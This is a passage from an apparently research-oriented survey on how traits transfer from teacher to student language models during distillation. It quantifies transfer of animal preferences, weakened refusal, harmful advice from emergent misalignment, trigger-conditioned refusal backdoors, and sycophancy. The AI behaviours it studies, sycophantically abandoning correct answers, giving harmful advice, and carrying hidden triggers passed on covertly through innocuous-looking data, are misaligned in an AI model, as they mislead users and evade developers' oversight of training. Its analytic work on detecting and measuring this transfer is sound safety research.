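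Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate at every rank. They found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning, and concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) instead tuned the rate separately for each rank and found that the lowest ranks transferred the most. After training on the same 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 correction named cats 87% of the time, and a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time.

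With 500,000 lists, students at every rank and the fully fine-tuned student all acquired the preference strongly. Full fine-tuning therefore seems to need far more data for transfer but does not prevent it. Penalties that keep the student's weights close to their starting values made transfer stronger. Feng and colleagues suggest that such restrictions favor simple solutions, and that adopting the teacher's preference is a simpler way to fit the numbers than memorizing them. For each setup they report the learning rate that produced the strongest preference, so their figures are closer to the maximum possible transfer than to what a typical developer would get.

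Rank may matter less in other models. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) tested the vision-language model Qwen3-VL with 100,000 number lists. The log-probability of the teacher's preferred answer rose by 3.87 at rank 8 and still by 3.42 at rank 256.

Dong and colleagues tested combinations of data and recipe. The table gives the average adjusted score for animals, which is zero when the student matches its control.

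| Training method | 10,000 examples | 40,000 examples | 80,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 2.86 | 9.60 | 10.03 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 3.20 | 9.46 | 10.69 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 0.41 | 1.68 | 3.18 |
| On-policy distillation | −0.15 | 1.30 | 2.15 |

The slope depends on the amount of data and the training recipe, not just on the teacher and student, so a study should report both alongside it. Testing only on-policy distillation with 10,000 examples would suggest that the slope is zero, while using rank 8 and 40,000 examples would suggest that it is steep. A developer who collects four times as much data for the next generation of students therefore can't use the last generation's slope to predict how they will turn out.

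The slope can also depend on the prompt used in testing. Nief and colleagues trained one student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher under a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested with that prompt and 0.9% with Qwen's default prompt, so its slope would be near 1 on the first test and near 0 on the second.

### What the explanations predict

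Researchers disagree about how a list of numbers can transmit a preference. Their explanations matter here to the extent that they predict which slopes will be steep.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that an instruction to love cats works much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the teacher's output. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that can change a model's behavior when added to its activations, the numbers that represent a text inside the model as it processes it. If the researchers are right, a preference should transfer only when adding the teacher's vector to an untrained model produces that preference.

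The experiment covered 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B. The vector's effect on the untrained model correlated at 0.75 with the student's eventual preference. The vector had no effect for four animals, including raccoons and frogs, and the student didn't acquire a preference for any of them. It had a strong effect for peacocks, but that preference transferred only when training ran for ten passes through the data instead of two, so the accuracy of the prediction also depends on the amount of training.

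Other evidence makes the explanation less certain. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* found that students imitated a steering vector if the researchers had used one to implant the teacher's preference, but not if they had used a prompt. Adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student multiplied transfer by 2.7 in Gemma and 1.8 in Llama, which suggests that quirks shared by the teacher and student help carry the preference. Tang and colleagues found that in Pythia, the effect of the steering vector no longer predicted transfer once they accounted for the strength of the teacher's preference.

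That last result is encouraging for regressing S on T, but T alone isn't always enough to predict S. In their on-policy experiments, Tang and colleagues trained teachers on synthetic documents to make them love bears. Moving the statements about bears from the end of each document to the beginning left the teacher about as fond of bears but substantially reduced what its student learned. Writing the statements in the first person made the teacher's preference stronger and its student's weaker. Two teachers with the same score and base model can therefore have quite different students, depending on how each teacher acquired the trait.

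*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* instead traces transfer to divergence tokens, the few positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. Leaving these tokens out of training mostly removed the effect, and paraphrasing the prompts was usually enough to suppress it. On this view, the slope should be near zero if the data contain few such positions or if training ignores them. Dong and colleagues found that leaving out divergence tokens works less well with more data. Leaving out only the first one in each example lowered the student's score from 2.0 to 1.1 with 10,000 examples, but only from 8.5 to 7.1 with 60,000.

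*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring each example before training by its "preference gap", which is the log-probability of a list under the trait instruction minus its average log-probability under neutral instructions. The gap, averaged over the teacher's own output, equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's output distribution under the trait instruction and its distribution under each neutral one. This average is zero only if the instruction leaves the output unchanged, in which case the student has nothing to learn from.

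Liu and colleagues sorted a teacher's lists by this gap and trained six students on 10,000 lists each. In Qwen, the student trained on the highest-gap lists strongly preferred owls, and the preference was much weaker in the others. In Llama, only the student trained on the highest-gap lists had any advantage. A filter that happens to remove high-gap lists would therefore lower the slope, even with the same teacher, student and number of examples.

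### From favorite animals to values

A favorite animal is easy to implant and count, but it is a poor substitute for a value. A value affects answers to many questions, comes in degrees, and often concerns subjects that developers have trained the model to avoid. Feng and colleagues suggest that more complex traits may need a higher LoRA rank to transfer well, and they call it an open question which complex behaviors can transfer. If they are right, the recipe with the steepest slope for owls might not have the steepest slope for political views.

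Some experiments have tested preferences that are closer to values. The 78% result for Trump shows that a student can pick up a politically loaded preference from numbers. However, the test measured which politician the student named as its favorite, and a student that names Trump may have the same opinions on taxes or immigration as before.

Feng and colleagues also studied preferences for the United Kingdom, Catholicism and Ronald Reagan. The teacher answered ordinary questions, and a filter removed any answer that referred to its favorite. Students picked up all three preferences, more strongly with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that positive sentiment toward Catholicism, Reagan and Stalin passed between model families through normal-looking text. But Feng and colleagues describe follow-up work in which human readers and language models could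 often identify subtle traces of the preference in this kind of data. Students may therefore be learning partly from what the text says, as they would from openly opinionated writing.

The broadest change came from a teacher that Dong and colleagues instructed to be evil, although its students were trained only on numbers. Language-model judges rated 2.0% of the control student's answers unsafe, compared with 10.7% for the student trained on 10,000 examples and 33.7% for the one trained on 40,000. In one sample exchange about politics, the students trained on 10,000 and 20,000 examples claimed to have no political beliefs, while the student trained on 40,000 supported authoritarianism and oppression. The change affected answers on many subjects, so it resembles a change in values more than a new favorite animal does. But the political exchange is a single example, and the teacher was instructed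 to be malicious rather than to hold a particular political view.

A student's stated favorite animal can differ from the one it writes about. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked to name their favorite animal in one word, but still brought up the teacher's favorite animal in everyday answers. They recommend measuring both. A questionnaire alone could likewise miss a leaning in values that shows up in the student's stories or advice.

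A more direct test would give several copies of one model the same political leaning at different strengths. These teachers and their students could answer World Values Survey questions, with the response options in both orders and under more than one system prompt. Regressing the students' answers on the teachers' would give a slope that measures how strongly students inherit a stated value, and the teachers with leanings of intermediate strength would show whether the relationship is linear.

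## Experiments that vary refusal and harmful advice by degrees

Experiments with favorite animals mostly compare two extremes. Teachers in between are easier to test with refusal, because an experimenter can weaken refusal in small steps and count the harmful answers after each one.

### Weakening refusal in five steps

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened refusal in two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in five steps. They used every version as a teacher and trained the students only on answers to 1,000 benign prompts. A matched control student trained on the unmodified teacher's answers.

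The test consisted of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public safety benchmark. GPT-4.1 labeled an answer unsafe if it meaningfully helped with or encouraged something harmful, so refusals, warnings and vague replies all counted as safe. GPT-4.1 also checked for gibberish, because a badly damaged model can fail to help without refusing. The score is the percentage of harmful answers, which is roughly 100 minus the refusal rate. Subtracting both the teacher's and the student's scores from 100 leaves the teacher-student slope unchanged.

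In Qwen2.5, transfer grew continuously as refusal weakened. The transfer ratio, which is the student's shift from its control divided by the teacher's shift from its unmodified version, reached 0.61. Llama-2 transferred less and had a sharp threshold. Its students barely changed until the two strongest steps, where the ratios were 0.25 and 0.32.

A least-squares line across the doses has a slope of about 0.53 for Qwen2.5 and 0.30 for Llama-2 (this reference's own arithmetic). All the teachers in each series are versions of one model, so these slopes have a causal interpretation, unlike slopes from a comparison of released models.

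### Why one line describes Llama-2 poorly

At the mildest step, the Llama-2 student gave harmful answers to 3% of the requests, its control to 2%, and the unmodified teacher to 1%. The ratio at this step was 0.33, which implies a rate of 4% for the weakened teacher, since (3 − 2)/(4 − 1) = 0.33. By the fourth step, the teacher's rate had reached 94%, which is 93 points above the unmodified teacher's. A ratio of 0.25 to 0.32 therefore puts the student 23 to 30 points above its control.

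The slope of 0.30 mostly reflects the difference between these two ends. For a teacher at 50%, the line predicts a student at about 17%, which is 15 points above the control. If transfer has a threshold, that student might still be near 2%, and the steep rise might come only at higher teacher rates.

A relationship that is straight in log-odds can look curved in percentages, but this probably can't produce a sharp threshold by itself. Suppose the student of the 94% teacher scores 25%, and we draw a straight line from the unmodified teacher and its control to this pair. For a teacher at 50%, the line predicts a student at 10% if it is drawn in log-odds and 14% if it is drawn in percentage points, a difference of only 4 points.

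The shape matters for the Price equation. If developers choose among teachers that all refuse nearly everything, the fraction of the teachers' differences that students inherit depends on the slope at that end of the range. For Llama-2, a slope fitted across the whole range would overstate that fraction.

It isn't clear why the two models differ. Comparing one model from each family can't separate the effect of the family from that of earlier safety training or any other difference between the models.

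### What 100 prompts can resolve

The ratio of 0.33 at Llama-2's mildest step depends on a single answer, although it is close to the 0.32 at a far stronger step. It would have been 0 if the student had given two harmful answers instead of three, and 0.67 if the student had given four. If the teacher had given two harmful answers instead of four, the ratio would have been 1.

If the answers are independent, the 95% interval for the gap between the student and its control runs from about −3 to 5 percentage points, and the interval for the teacher's shift runs from about −1 to 7. Since the teacher's shift is the ratio's denominator and could be zero, the data are compatible with practically any ratio, and this one should be left out of any average. Regressing the student's score on the teacher's works better, because a dose that barely moves the teacher has little influence on the estimated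 slope.

The ratios at the strong steps are much more precise. With a denominator of 93 points, a ratio of 0.25 has an interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.35, and a ratio of 0.32 has one of roughly 0.22 to 0.42. These intervals overlap so much that there is little reason to think transfer was more complete at one step than at the other.

These intervals account only for the choice of test prompts, not for variation between training runs or between samples of the teacher's answers. In experiments with implanted animal preferences, Nief and colleagues found that a new sample from the same teacher can change the result considerably. Using the same judge and requests for both teacher and student could also produce shared errors, which the control student only partly cancels.

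A longer test would help at the mild end, but a researcher would need about 3,800 requests for each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a student at 3% from a control at 2%. Choosing requests on which mildly weakened teachers differ more would probably take less work.

### Harmful advice across domains and tasks

A model that refuses harmful requests can still give harmful answers to harmless questions, for example by telling someone who feels well on an antidepressant to stop taking it. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to give answers like this. The answers covered three domains (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization), and each teacher learned from 4,100 harmful answers in just one of the 12 combinations.

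The teachers then gave harmful answers in the other combinations too. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning that narrow training on bad examples makes a model behave badly more broadly. The behavior spread further in some teachers than in others, and we can use these differences to estimate a slope, although nobody set them deliberately.

Every student started from the same aligned model as its teacher and trained on 240 ordinary prompts covering 29 topics. Some students learned from the teacher's text, some matched its full probabilities on that text, and some used on-policy distillation, writing their own text for the teacher to score. For the first two methods, a filter with a stricter standard than the test's removed harmful or incoherent answers. Gemini-2.5-Flash judged the results. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over all 12 combinations and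 grouped by the task on which the teacher had learned to misbehave. The rates come from Askin and colleagues, and the slopes are this reference's own calculations, made by regressing the four student averages in each row on the four teacher averages.

| | Advice | Summarization | Tutoring | Critique | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B teachers** | 59.6 | 22.7 | 69.4 | 56.7 | |
| Students, teacher's text | 33.7 | 15.4 | 41.5 | 28.4 | 0.52 |
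| Students, on-policy | 46.5 | 17.7 | 59.2 | 41.3 | 0.84 |
| Students, full probabilities | 45.7 | 18.6 | 54.9 | 40.4 | 0.75 |
| **OLMo-3-7B teachers** | 52.3 | 24.2 | 62.7 | 46.7 | |
| Students, teacher's text | 28.8 | 15.8 | 36.1 | 24.4 | 0.51 |
| Students, on-policy | 40.7 | 18.4 | 54.5 | 32.4 | 0.91 |
| Students, full probabilities | 37.8 | 19.9 | 53.7 | 32.6 | 0.83 |

Students inherited more through on-policy distillation than through text, even though they never trained on the teacher's own writing. Askin and colleagues suggest that the teacher's scores are more effective when they apply to text the student is already likely to produce. Alternatively, on-policy distillation might only have reinforced the few harmful answers that students produced themselves. To test this, the researchers filtered out such answers before each update, which left 80–85% of the samples. Filtering made almost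 no difference; the Llama students scored 39.6% with the filter and 39.3% without it.

The advantage of on-policy distillation over text grows with more passes through the data. Llama students averaged 34.8% with on-policy distillation and 31.9% with text after one pass, and 42.2% and 33.5% after three. On-policy distillation and full probabilities are too close to rank, since on-policy distillation is slightly ahead for Llama in the table above but slightly behind in the paper's pass-by-pass results.

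Each teacher has one student per method, so there is no selection, and the transmission term equals the whole change in the average. For Llama, it is −22.3 points with text, −10.9 with on-policy distillation and −12.2 with full probabilities. Students were safer than their teachers on average under every method, but under two of the three they still inherited most of the difference between a bad teacher and a worse one.

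The slopes are uncertain because each comes from only four points, and the summarization teachers lie far from the rest. Leaving them out raises the on-policy slope to about 1.4 in both models, so the relationship may curve upward, as it did in Llama-2. The slope is also unreliable when the teachers hardly differ. If the same OLMo students are grouped by their teachers' domain instead of task, the three teacher averages lie between 45.5% and 47.9%, and the slope for training on text falls from 0.51 to −0.56, almost certainly because of noise.

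The scoring leaves refusals out of the total number of answers, so a student that refuses half the prompts is scored only on the other half. If a teacher passed on a habit of refusing along with its bad advice, the score would not reflect it. The judge's verdicts matched a human annotator's on 88% of the summaries checked and on 92–96% of the answers in the other three tasks.

### Separating the teacher's influence from the data's

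When a student trains on its teacher's text, the teacher supplies both the text and the training targets. When a student instead trains to match probabilities, one model can write the text while another provides the probabilities at each token. Askin and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B, using one teacher with harmful habits from medical tutoring and another with harmful habits from sports summaries. The table gives the students' rates of harmful answers in four areas.

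| Teacher | Writer of the text | Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | Medical advice | Finance tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 65.2 | 25.8 | 74.8 | 45.2 |
| Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | 61.5 | 26.5 | 76.0 | 42.8 |
| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring | 5.0 | 19.5 | 20.8 | 5.8 |
| Sports summaries | Sports summaries | 8.5 | 24.5 | 22.2 | 10.5 |

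Changing the teacher moved the medical tutoring score by more than 50 points, while changing the writer moved no score by more than five, so the teacher largely determined where the student misbehaved. The misbehavior also followed the task more than the subject. A student whose teacher was a bad medical tutor was more likely to tutor badly in finance than to write bad medical summaries.

The training data had more influence on how much the student inherited. In a test with Llama, the teachers averaged 83.3% harmful answers across four combinations, and the original model averaged 6.7%. Students trained on the teachers' answers to the 240 ordinary prompts reached 57.6%. Those trained on answers to 7,500 math problems reached only 25.6%, despite having over six times as many examples. The transfer ratio, measured from the original model instead of a control student, was 0.66 for the ordinary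 prompts and 0.25 for the math. Askin and colleagues suggest that math contains fewer divergence tokens, the places where a harmful teacher and a safe one would write something different.

Students could pick up some of the trait even from text the teacher didn't write. When they matched the teacher's probabilities on the math benchmark's own reference solutions, they averaged 21.8% harmful answers, compared with 28.0% when the teacher wrote the solutions. Filtering text for harmful content can't do much to prevent this, since correct solutions to math problems contain nothing harmful.

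Askin and colleagues also reversed the direction of training. They trained Llama students that gave harmful answers 75.3% of the time to match an aligned teacher's probabilities. Training on ordinary prompts cut the rate to 0.4%, and training on the same harmful examples that had corrupted the students still cut it to 3.3%. The students ended up almost at the aligned teacher's level, whereas safe students trained by a harmful teacher had moved only part of the way toward its level.

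This asymmetry conflicts with the rule S = B + b(T − B), in which training closes a fixed fraction b of the gap between student and teacher. Here b was close to 1 when training made students safer and clearly less than 1 when it made them less safe. A slope estimated only from students that started out safe would badly underestimate how much a safe teacher changes an unsafe student. Askin and colleagues think the models' original safety training may be responsible, because removing a recent change could be easier than overcoming extensive earlier training.

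### Refusal that depends on a trigger

The harmful teachers misbehaved on many kinds of prompts. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* planted a much narrower habit in its teachers. They refused at least 98.5% of the time when the prompt contained the trigger, and answered almost normally when it didn't.

A natural measure of inheritance is the increase in refusal that the trigger causes in the student, divided by the increase it causes in the teacher. The ratios below are for the trigger that transferred best, a combination of words common in the training prompts. The students trained on 3,000 everyday questions. The two teachers, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B, each had one student of the same size and one smaller student.

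| Student | Teacher's text | Teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-4B | 0.00 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-2B | −0.01 | 0.52 |

According to the paper, a teacher that answers normally without the trigger produces text with little evidence of the habit. But its probabilities can shift slightly without changing its words, and a student trained to match those probabilities can learn from the shifts.

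The training recipe may also have contributed. These students were trained with full fine-tuning, which Feng and colleagues found needs far more data than LoRA to pass on an animal preference through text. However, another experiment in the paper found transfer through text. Qwen3-0.6B scored 57.3% on a science test after training on everyday answers from a teacher trained for the test, compared with 49.2% when the teacher had no such training. This suggests that a broad change in the teacher could pass through its text even though a conditional habit did not.

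In this experiment, the teacher's score poorly predicted the student's. All the Gemma-4B teachers refused 100% of triggered prompts, whatever their trigger. Students of the same size, trained to match the teachers' probabilities on everyday questions, refused between 41.5% and 85.5%, depending on the trigger. Most of the experiments used a single training run, so some of that variation may be due to chance.

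The results also depended heavily on how refusals were counted. Research on planted triggers usually looks for one exact sentence. By that measure every student scored 0%, including the one that the language-model judge scored at 85.5%, because students that had learned to refuse used different wording. A slope based on exact matches would have been zero. The judge seems more reliable, since it agreed with human labels on 98% of a sample of 50 answers.

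### From chosen doses to ordinary teachers

These experiments are strong evidence that a teacher's readiness to refuse or to give harmful advice can affect its student's, at least when the two come from the same base family. Cross-family pairs need separate experiments. The slope for safety behaviors also varied. It was near zero for a triggered refusal passed on through text and about 0.9 for harmful advice passed on through on-policy distillation, and it changed with the prompts.

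These slopes are harder to apply to the teachers developers use. König and colleagues' Llama-2 teachers ranged from 1% harmful answers to at least 94%. Ordinary chat models cover far less of that range on a standard test, and many that Al Hasan and Biswas tested were already at the bottom of the scale. Developers are therefore mostly choosing among teachers at the safe end, where the Llama-2 students' behavior barely changed and 100 prompts are too few to distinguish a small slope from none. The Qwen2.5 result is more worrying for developers because transfer had no threshold, so even small differences between teachers could reach their students.

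An experiment with chosen doses also can't measure the selection term of the Price equation, because that term depends on the mix of real teachers. Ordinary teachers also differ in several traits at once. One that refuses less may also be more capable, more verbose or more sycophantic, and its students may inherit any of these traits. A regression across ordinary teachers would therefore combine the effect of refusal with the effects of traits that tend to accompany it, while an experiment that changes only refusal isolates its effect.

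## Sycophancy regressed on the scores of naturally differing teachers

Ordinary teacher models differ in sycophancy even when no one has deliberately made them differ. Blank and colleagues used nine such teachers to train copies of one base model, then compared the students' sycophancy with the teachers'. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to repeating Galton's regression for a behavioral trait in language models. The main difference from Galton's work is that each student was trained to imitate one teacher and avoid imitating another.

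### The test and the teachers

The score is the share of correct answers that a model abandons under the 11 objections. To find questions that every model could answer, the researchers gave the 14,042 test questions in MMLU to all 49 models in the study. Only 1,032 qualified, and the test uses 1,000 of these.

Each score rests on 11,000 answers, so random error is below one percentage point for every teacher. The wording of the objection affects the score far more. OLMo 3, after its preference stage, never gave way to one objection but gave way to another 92% of the time.

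The four Qwen3 teachers scored between 0.6% and 13.6% on sycophancy, the three Llama 3 teachers between 24.2% and 44.9%, and the two OLMo 2 teachers 27.1% and 46.4%. For each student, the researchers picked two teachers from one family. One wrote all the chosen responses and the other all the rejected ones. The researchers trained every student with direct preference optimization (DPO), starting from the supervised fine-tuned version of OLMo 3 7B, which scored 12.5%. The paper reports 15 new students, and its appendix lists 16 pairs of teachers.

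### Why the predictor is a ratio

For each student with two teachers, Blank and colleagues combined the teachers' sycophancy rates into a single number, the logarithm of their ratio. They justify this choice from the training objective.

Let p_C(y) be the probability that the chosen teacher writes response y, and p_R(y) the probability that the rejected teacher does. Suppose we see two responses, y and y′, one from each teacher, and have to guess which one carries the "chosen" label. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it is y are

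[p_C(y) · p_R(y′)] / [p_C(y′) · p_R(y)].

DPO in effect trains the student to make this guess. It gives each response a reward, β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)], where π is the student's probability for the response, π₀ is the probability before training, and β is a constant that sets the strength of the update. The difference between the two rewards serves as the log-odds of the guess. The guesses are therefore best when, for each prompt,

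β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] = ln[p_C(y)/p_R(y)] + constant.

The student should become more likely to write whatever the chosen teacher writes relatively more often than the rejected teacher, even if both write it rarely. Replacing response probabilities with the teachers' rates of giving in, s_C and s_R, gives the predictor ln(s_C/s_R). For Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B, the predictor is ln(13.6/0.6) ≈ 3.1. For OLMo 2 7B over OLMo 2 32B, it is only 0.54, although those two teachers' rates differ by more percentage points.

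The last step may not hold. The training prompts contain almost no users who object to an answer, so the objective doesn't guarantee that a difference on the test also appears in the training text. The formula is also approximate for high rates. If giving in and standing firm are the only two outcomes, the same reasoning gives a difference in log-odds, which is 0.85 for the OLMo 2 pair instead of 0.54.

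### The regression and the reversed labels

The log-ratio explained most of the variation among students, with an R² of 0.76 and a correlation of 0.83. The 0.83 is presumably a rank correlation, since an R² of 0.76 implies an ordinary correlation of 0.87. Refitting the line to the 16 pairs in the appendix gives a slope of 6.4 percentage points per unit of log-ratio, so doubling the ratio of the teachers' rates adds about 4.4 points to the student's rate.

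The most persuasive evidence comes from swapping the labels. When Qwen3-32B's responses were labeled chosen and Qwen3-0.6B's rejected, the student gave in 35% of the time according to the paper's text and 38.1% according to its appendix. When the labels on the same responses were reversed, the student gave in 0.6% of the time, well below its starting rate of 12.5%. The appendix contains five more pairs that the researchers ran in both directions.

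| Teachers, more sycophantic one first | Student when the first is chosen | Student when the second is chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%), Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%), Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 36.5% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%), Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 28.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (44.9%), Llama-3.2-1B (24.2%) | 22.2% | 5.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%), OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | 17.9% | 11.9% |
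| Qwen3-4B (6.7%), Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 6.6% | 24.5% |

In five of the six cases, the student was more sycophantic when the more sycophantic teacher wrote the chosen responses. The exception is a pair whose scores differ by only 1.4 points.

With only the chosen responses from OLMo 3's published preference data, the student reached 21.3%, compared with 31.6% for DPO on both kinds. Six other methods that use both kinds of response produced rates of 32% to 45%. (The highest figure is doubtful, because that student gave no readable answer to almost half the objections.)

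When Blank and colleagues retrained Tülu 3 8B on responses from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, its score rose from 11.4% to 27.0%, or about 16 points, compared with about 26 for OLMo 3. The effect therefore has the same direction in both models, though its slope might differ. The prompts also differed, so the base model may not be the reason for the smaller gain.

### What the training data contain

An audit of OLMo 3's preference data did not find that the chosen responses openly flattered or deferred to users, which would have made the result unsurprising. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn, and only 11 of about 260,000 involve a user correcting a fact. A language-model judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one of the two responses endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. Based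 on their content, the examples should teach the student to correct people.

The researchers also could not find a small group of examples responsible for the effect. They scored each example by how closely the difference between its two responses inside the model resembled the change that DPO makes on the sycophancy test. Removing the 60,000 highest-scoring examples did not reduce sycophancy. Transfer increased with the amount of data, as it did with implanted animal preferences. Students trained on random subsets scored 14.3% with 10,000 pairs, 27.3% with 50,000 and 33.0% with 100,000.

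In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) repeated the audit with a different internal measure of sycophancy. Their judge labeled fewer than 1% of the examples sycophantic, and more of those were rejected responses than chosen ones. Removing 30,000 examples lowered sycophancy slightly.

### Averaging over many teachers

For the half of OLMo 3's preference data that came from a pool of 23 models, Blank and colleagues computed one average for the chosen side and another for the rejected side. If model i wrote n_i of the chosen responses and has sycophancy rate σ_i, the chosen average is

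(Σ n_i σ_i) / (Σ n_i).

These averages are like Galton's mid-parent height, except that each model counts in proportion to how much it wrote, and the two sides have opposite effects. A student trained only on this half of the data scored 21.1%, and the researchers report that the correlation still holds when they include that student. They suggest that mixing models dilutes the influence of any very sycophantic one.

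An ordinary average suits the derivation because a random mixture of models gives in at the average of their rates. For a pool split equally between Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the ordinary average is 7.1%, while averaging the logarithms corresponds to 2.9%. But GPT-4.1 picked the winners and losers, so the responses were not a random sample of each model's output. Neither average can be calculated for the published Tülu 3 data, because the records don't identify which model wrote each response.

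### Sycophancy or size?

Larger teachers tended to be more sycophantic, and the larger teacher was chosen in ten of the 16 pairs. The student might therefore be picking up some other difference between large and small models, with sycophancy as a side effect. Blank and colleagues do not compare these explanations in the regression, but their published rates make the comparison possible. The table shows how well each predictor does alone across the 16 pairs.

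| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Log-ratio of the teachers' sycophancy rates | 0.77 |
| Log-ratio of the teachers' parameter counts | 0.82 |
| Difference in the teachers' MMLU accuracy | 0.80 |
| Difference in the teachers' sycophancy, in percentage points | 0.29 |
| Sycophancy of the chosen teacher alone | 0.01 |

Size predicts the students' sycophancy slightly better than the teachers' sycophancy does. When one regression includes both log-ratios, the coefficient on sycophancy falls from 6.4 to 2.8, with a 95% interval of about −0.3 to 5.9. This interval is too narrow because the regression treats pairs that share teachers as independent.

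Reversing the labels doesn't separate the effect of sycophancy from that of size, because it reverses both differences. Only two pairs are informative, those in which the smaller teacher is more sycophantic. In the OLMo 2 pair, the more sycophantic teacher's students scored 6 points higher on sycophancy. In the pair of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, the larger teacher's students scored 18 points higher, but those teachers are almost equally sycophantic, so some other difference between them must matter a great deal.

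Independent evidence suggests that students learn from differences in quality. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which introduced the strong-chosen, weak-rejected design, trained students on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen2.5 models. The quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses strongly predicted how much the students improved on benchmarks. A student that learns to be less like a very weak model could easily change in several ways at once.

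Fel and colleagues showed that a student can learn from a stronger teacher without becoming much more sycophantic. During DPO, they penalized the student when an internal direction associated with sycophancy affected which response it preferred. OLMo 3 7B kept nearly all of its benchmark gains while its sycophancy stayed close to the starting level, and the method also worked on two larger models, with 13 billion and 32 billion parameters. The experiment doesn't show which property of the teacher makes the student more sycophantic without the penalty.

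A better test would use more teachers that are large but not very sycophantic, or small but very sycophantic. Such teachers should exist, since *Check My Work?* (2025), which simulated students suggesting wrong answers to a model, found that more capable models were less sycophantic. Another option is to use two copies of one model as the teachers and change only the sycophancy of one.

### Which doubts the reversal removes

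The reversal rules out several other explanations. Both students start from the same weights and train on the same prompts and responses by the same method, so the difference between them can't come from shared ancestry, the topics of the prompts, or a general tendency of DPO to make models sycophantic.

It does not make up for the small number of teachers. The close fit of the full regression depends largely on one very small teacher, Qwen3-0.6B. The six pairs that include it, out of 16, account for most of the spread in the predictor. Without them, the slope is almost unchanged at 6.2, but R² drops to 0.18 and the slope's 95% interval runs from about −5 to 17.

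The reversal also can't show that students inherit sycophancy in general, because all the teachers and students took the same test. The appendix reports results for six further objections that name a specific wrong answer ("No, the answer is B"). On these, the supposedly firm teacher, Qwen3-0.6B, gives in more often than Qwen3-32B, 59.1% to 54.0%. Yet the student with Qwen3-32B as its chosen teacher still gives in more often than the reversed student, 98.7% to 81.7%. Across all 16 pairs, the log-ratio on these objections explains about 2% of the variance in students.

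A ceiling effect is partly responsible, as 13 of the 16 students score above 93%. Blank and colleagues consider the choice of objections unimportant because most models keep their rank when the objections change, but the Qwen3 teachers do not. Qwen3-0.6B may repeat its answer unless the user supplies another, and students trained against it may learn to reconsider when asked. That would be a different trait from deferring to the user.

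Other tests also show smaller changes. *Don't Blame The Preferences* found that OLMo 3's preference stage added 3.3 points on its test of abandoned answers, 2.2 on agreement with opinions and 4.0 on social sycophancy, compared with 19 points on the 11 objections. It also notes that much of the supervised fine-tuning data came from frontier models. A student's score before the preference stage may therefore already reflect sycophancy inherited from earlier teachers.

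### Why this slope differs from an ordinary one

The ordinary slope b is in student points per teacher point, whereas the slope of 6.4 is in points per unit of log-ratio. Dividing 6.4 by the chosen teacher's rate converts it to the units of b. One extra point of sycophancy in the chosen teacher adds about 0.5 points to the student when that teacher's rate is near 13.6%, but only 0.14 when it is near 45%. An extra point in the rejected teacher lowers the student's score by 6.4 divided by the rejected teacher's rate. Because these effects vary with the teachers' rates, no single value of b describes them.

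A student that imitates its teacher moves toward the teacher's score and should stop there, so a student that starts at 12.5% with a teacher at 13.6% should end no higher than 13.6%. The student trained on the contrast between Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B reached 38.1%, far above both scores. If we count the chosen teacher as the parent, the transmission term for this pair is +24.5 points, which reflects the contrast between the teachers more than the parent's own score.

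Regressing students' sycophancy scores on those of their chosen teachers alone gives a slope of only 0.09, because families with sycophantic chosen teachers also have sycophantic rejected teachers, and their effects on the student largely cancel. Comparing only pairs from the same teacher family raises the slope to about 0.8, with a standard error of 0.4, though the rejected teachers still vary within each family.

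Evidence on sycophancy in ordinary distillation is much thinner. In *Subliminal Corruption*, Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) trained a GPT-2 teacher to agree with users' false statements more than 90% of the time. The students began as copies of a GPT-2 model trained to correct such statements, then trained on between 100 and 8,000 lists of numbers written by the teacher. With about 250 lists, a student's sycophancy jumped to roughly 94% and stayed near that level with more data.

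If the result is accurate, inheritance was almost complete and took far fewer examples than the animal experiments needed. It should be treated with caution because GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, and the judge, a program that measures how similar two sentences are, may not reliably distinguish agreeing with a claim from denying it. The study also had only one sycophantic teacher, so it can't show whether a moderately sycophantic teacher would have had a moderately sycophantic student.

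## Crossing teachers with students from other model families

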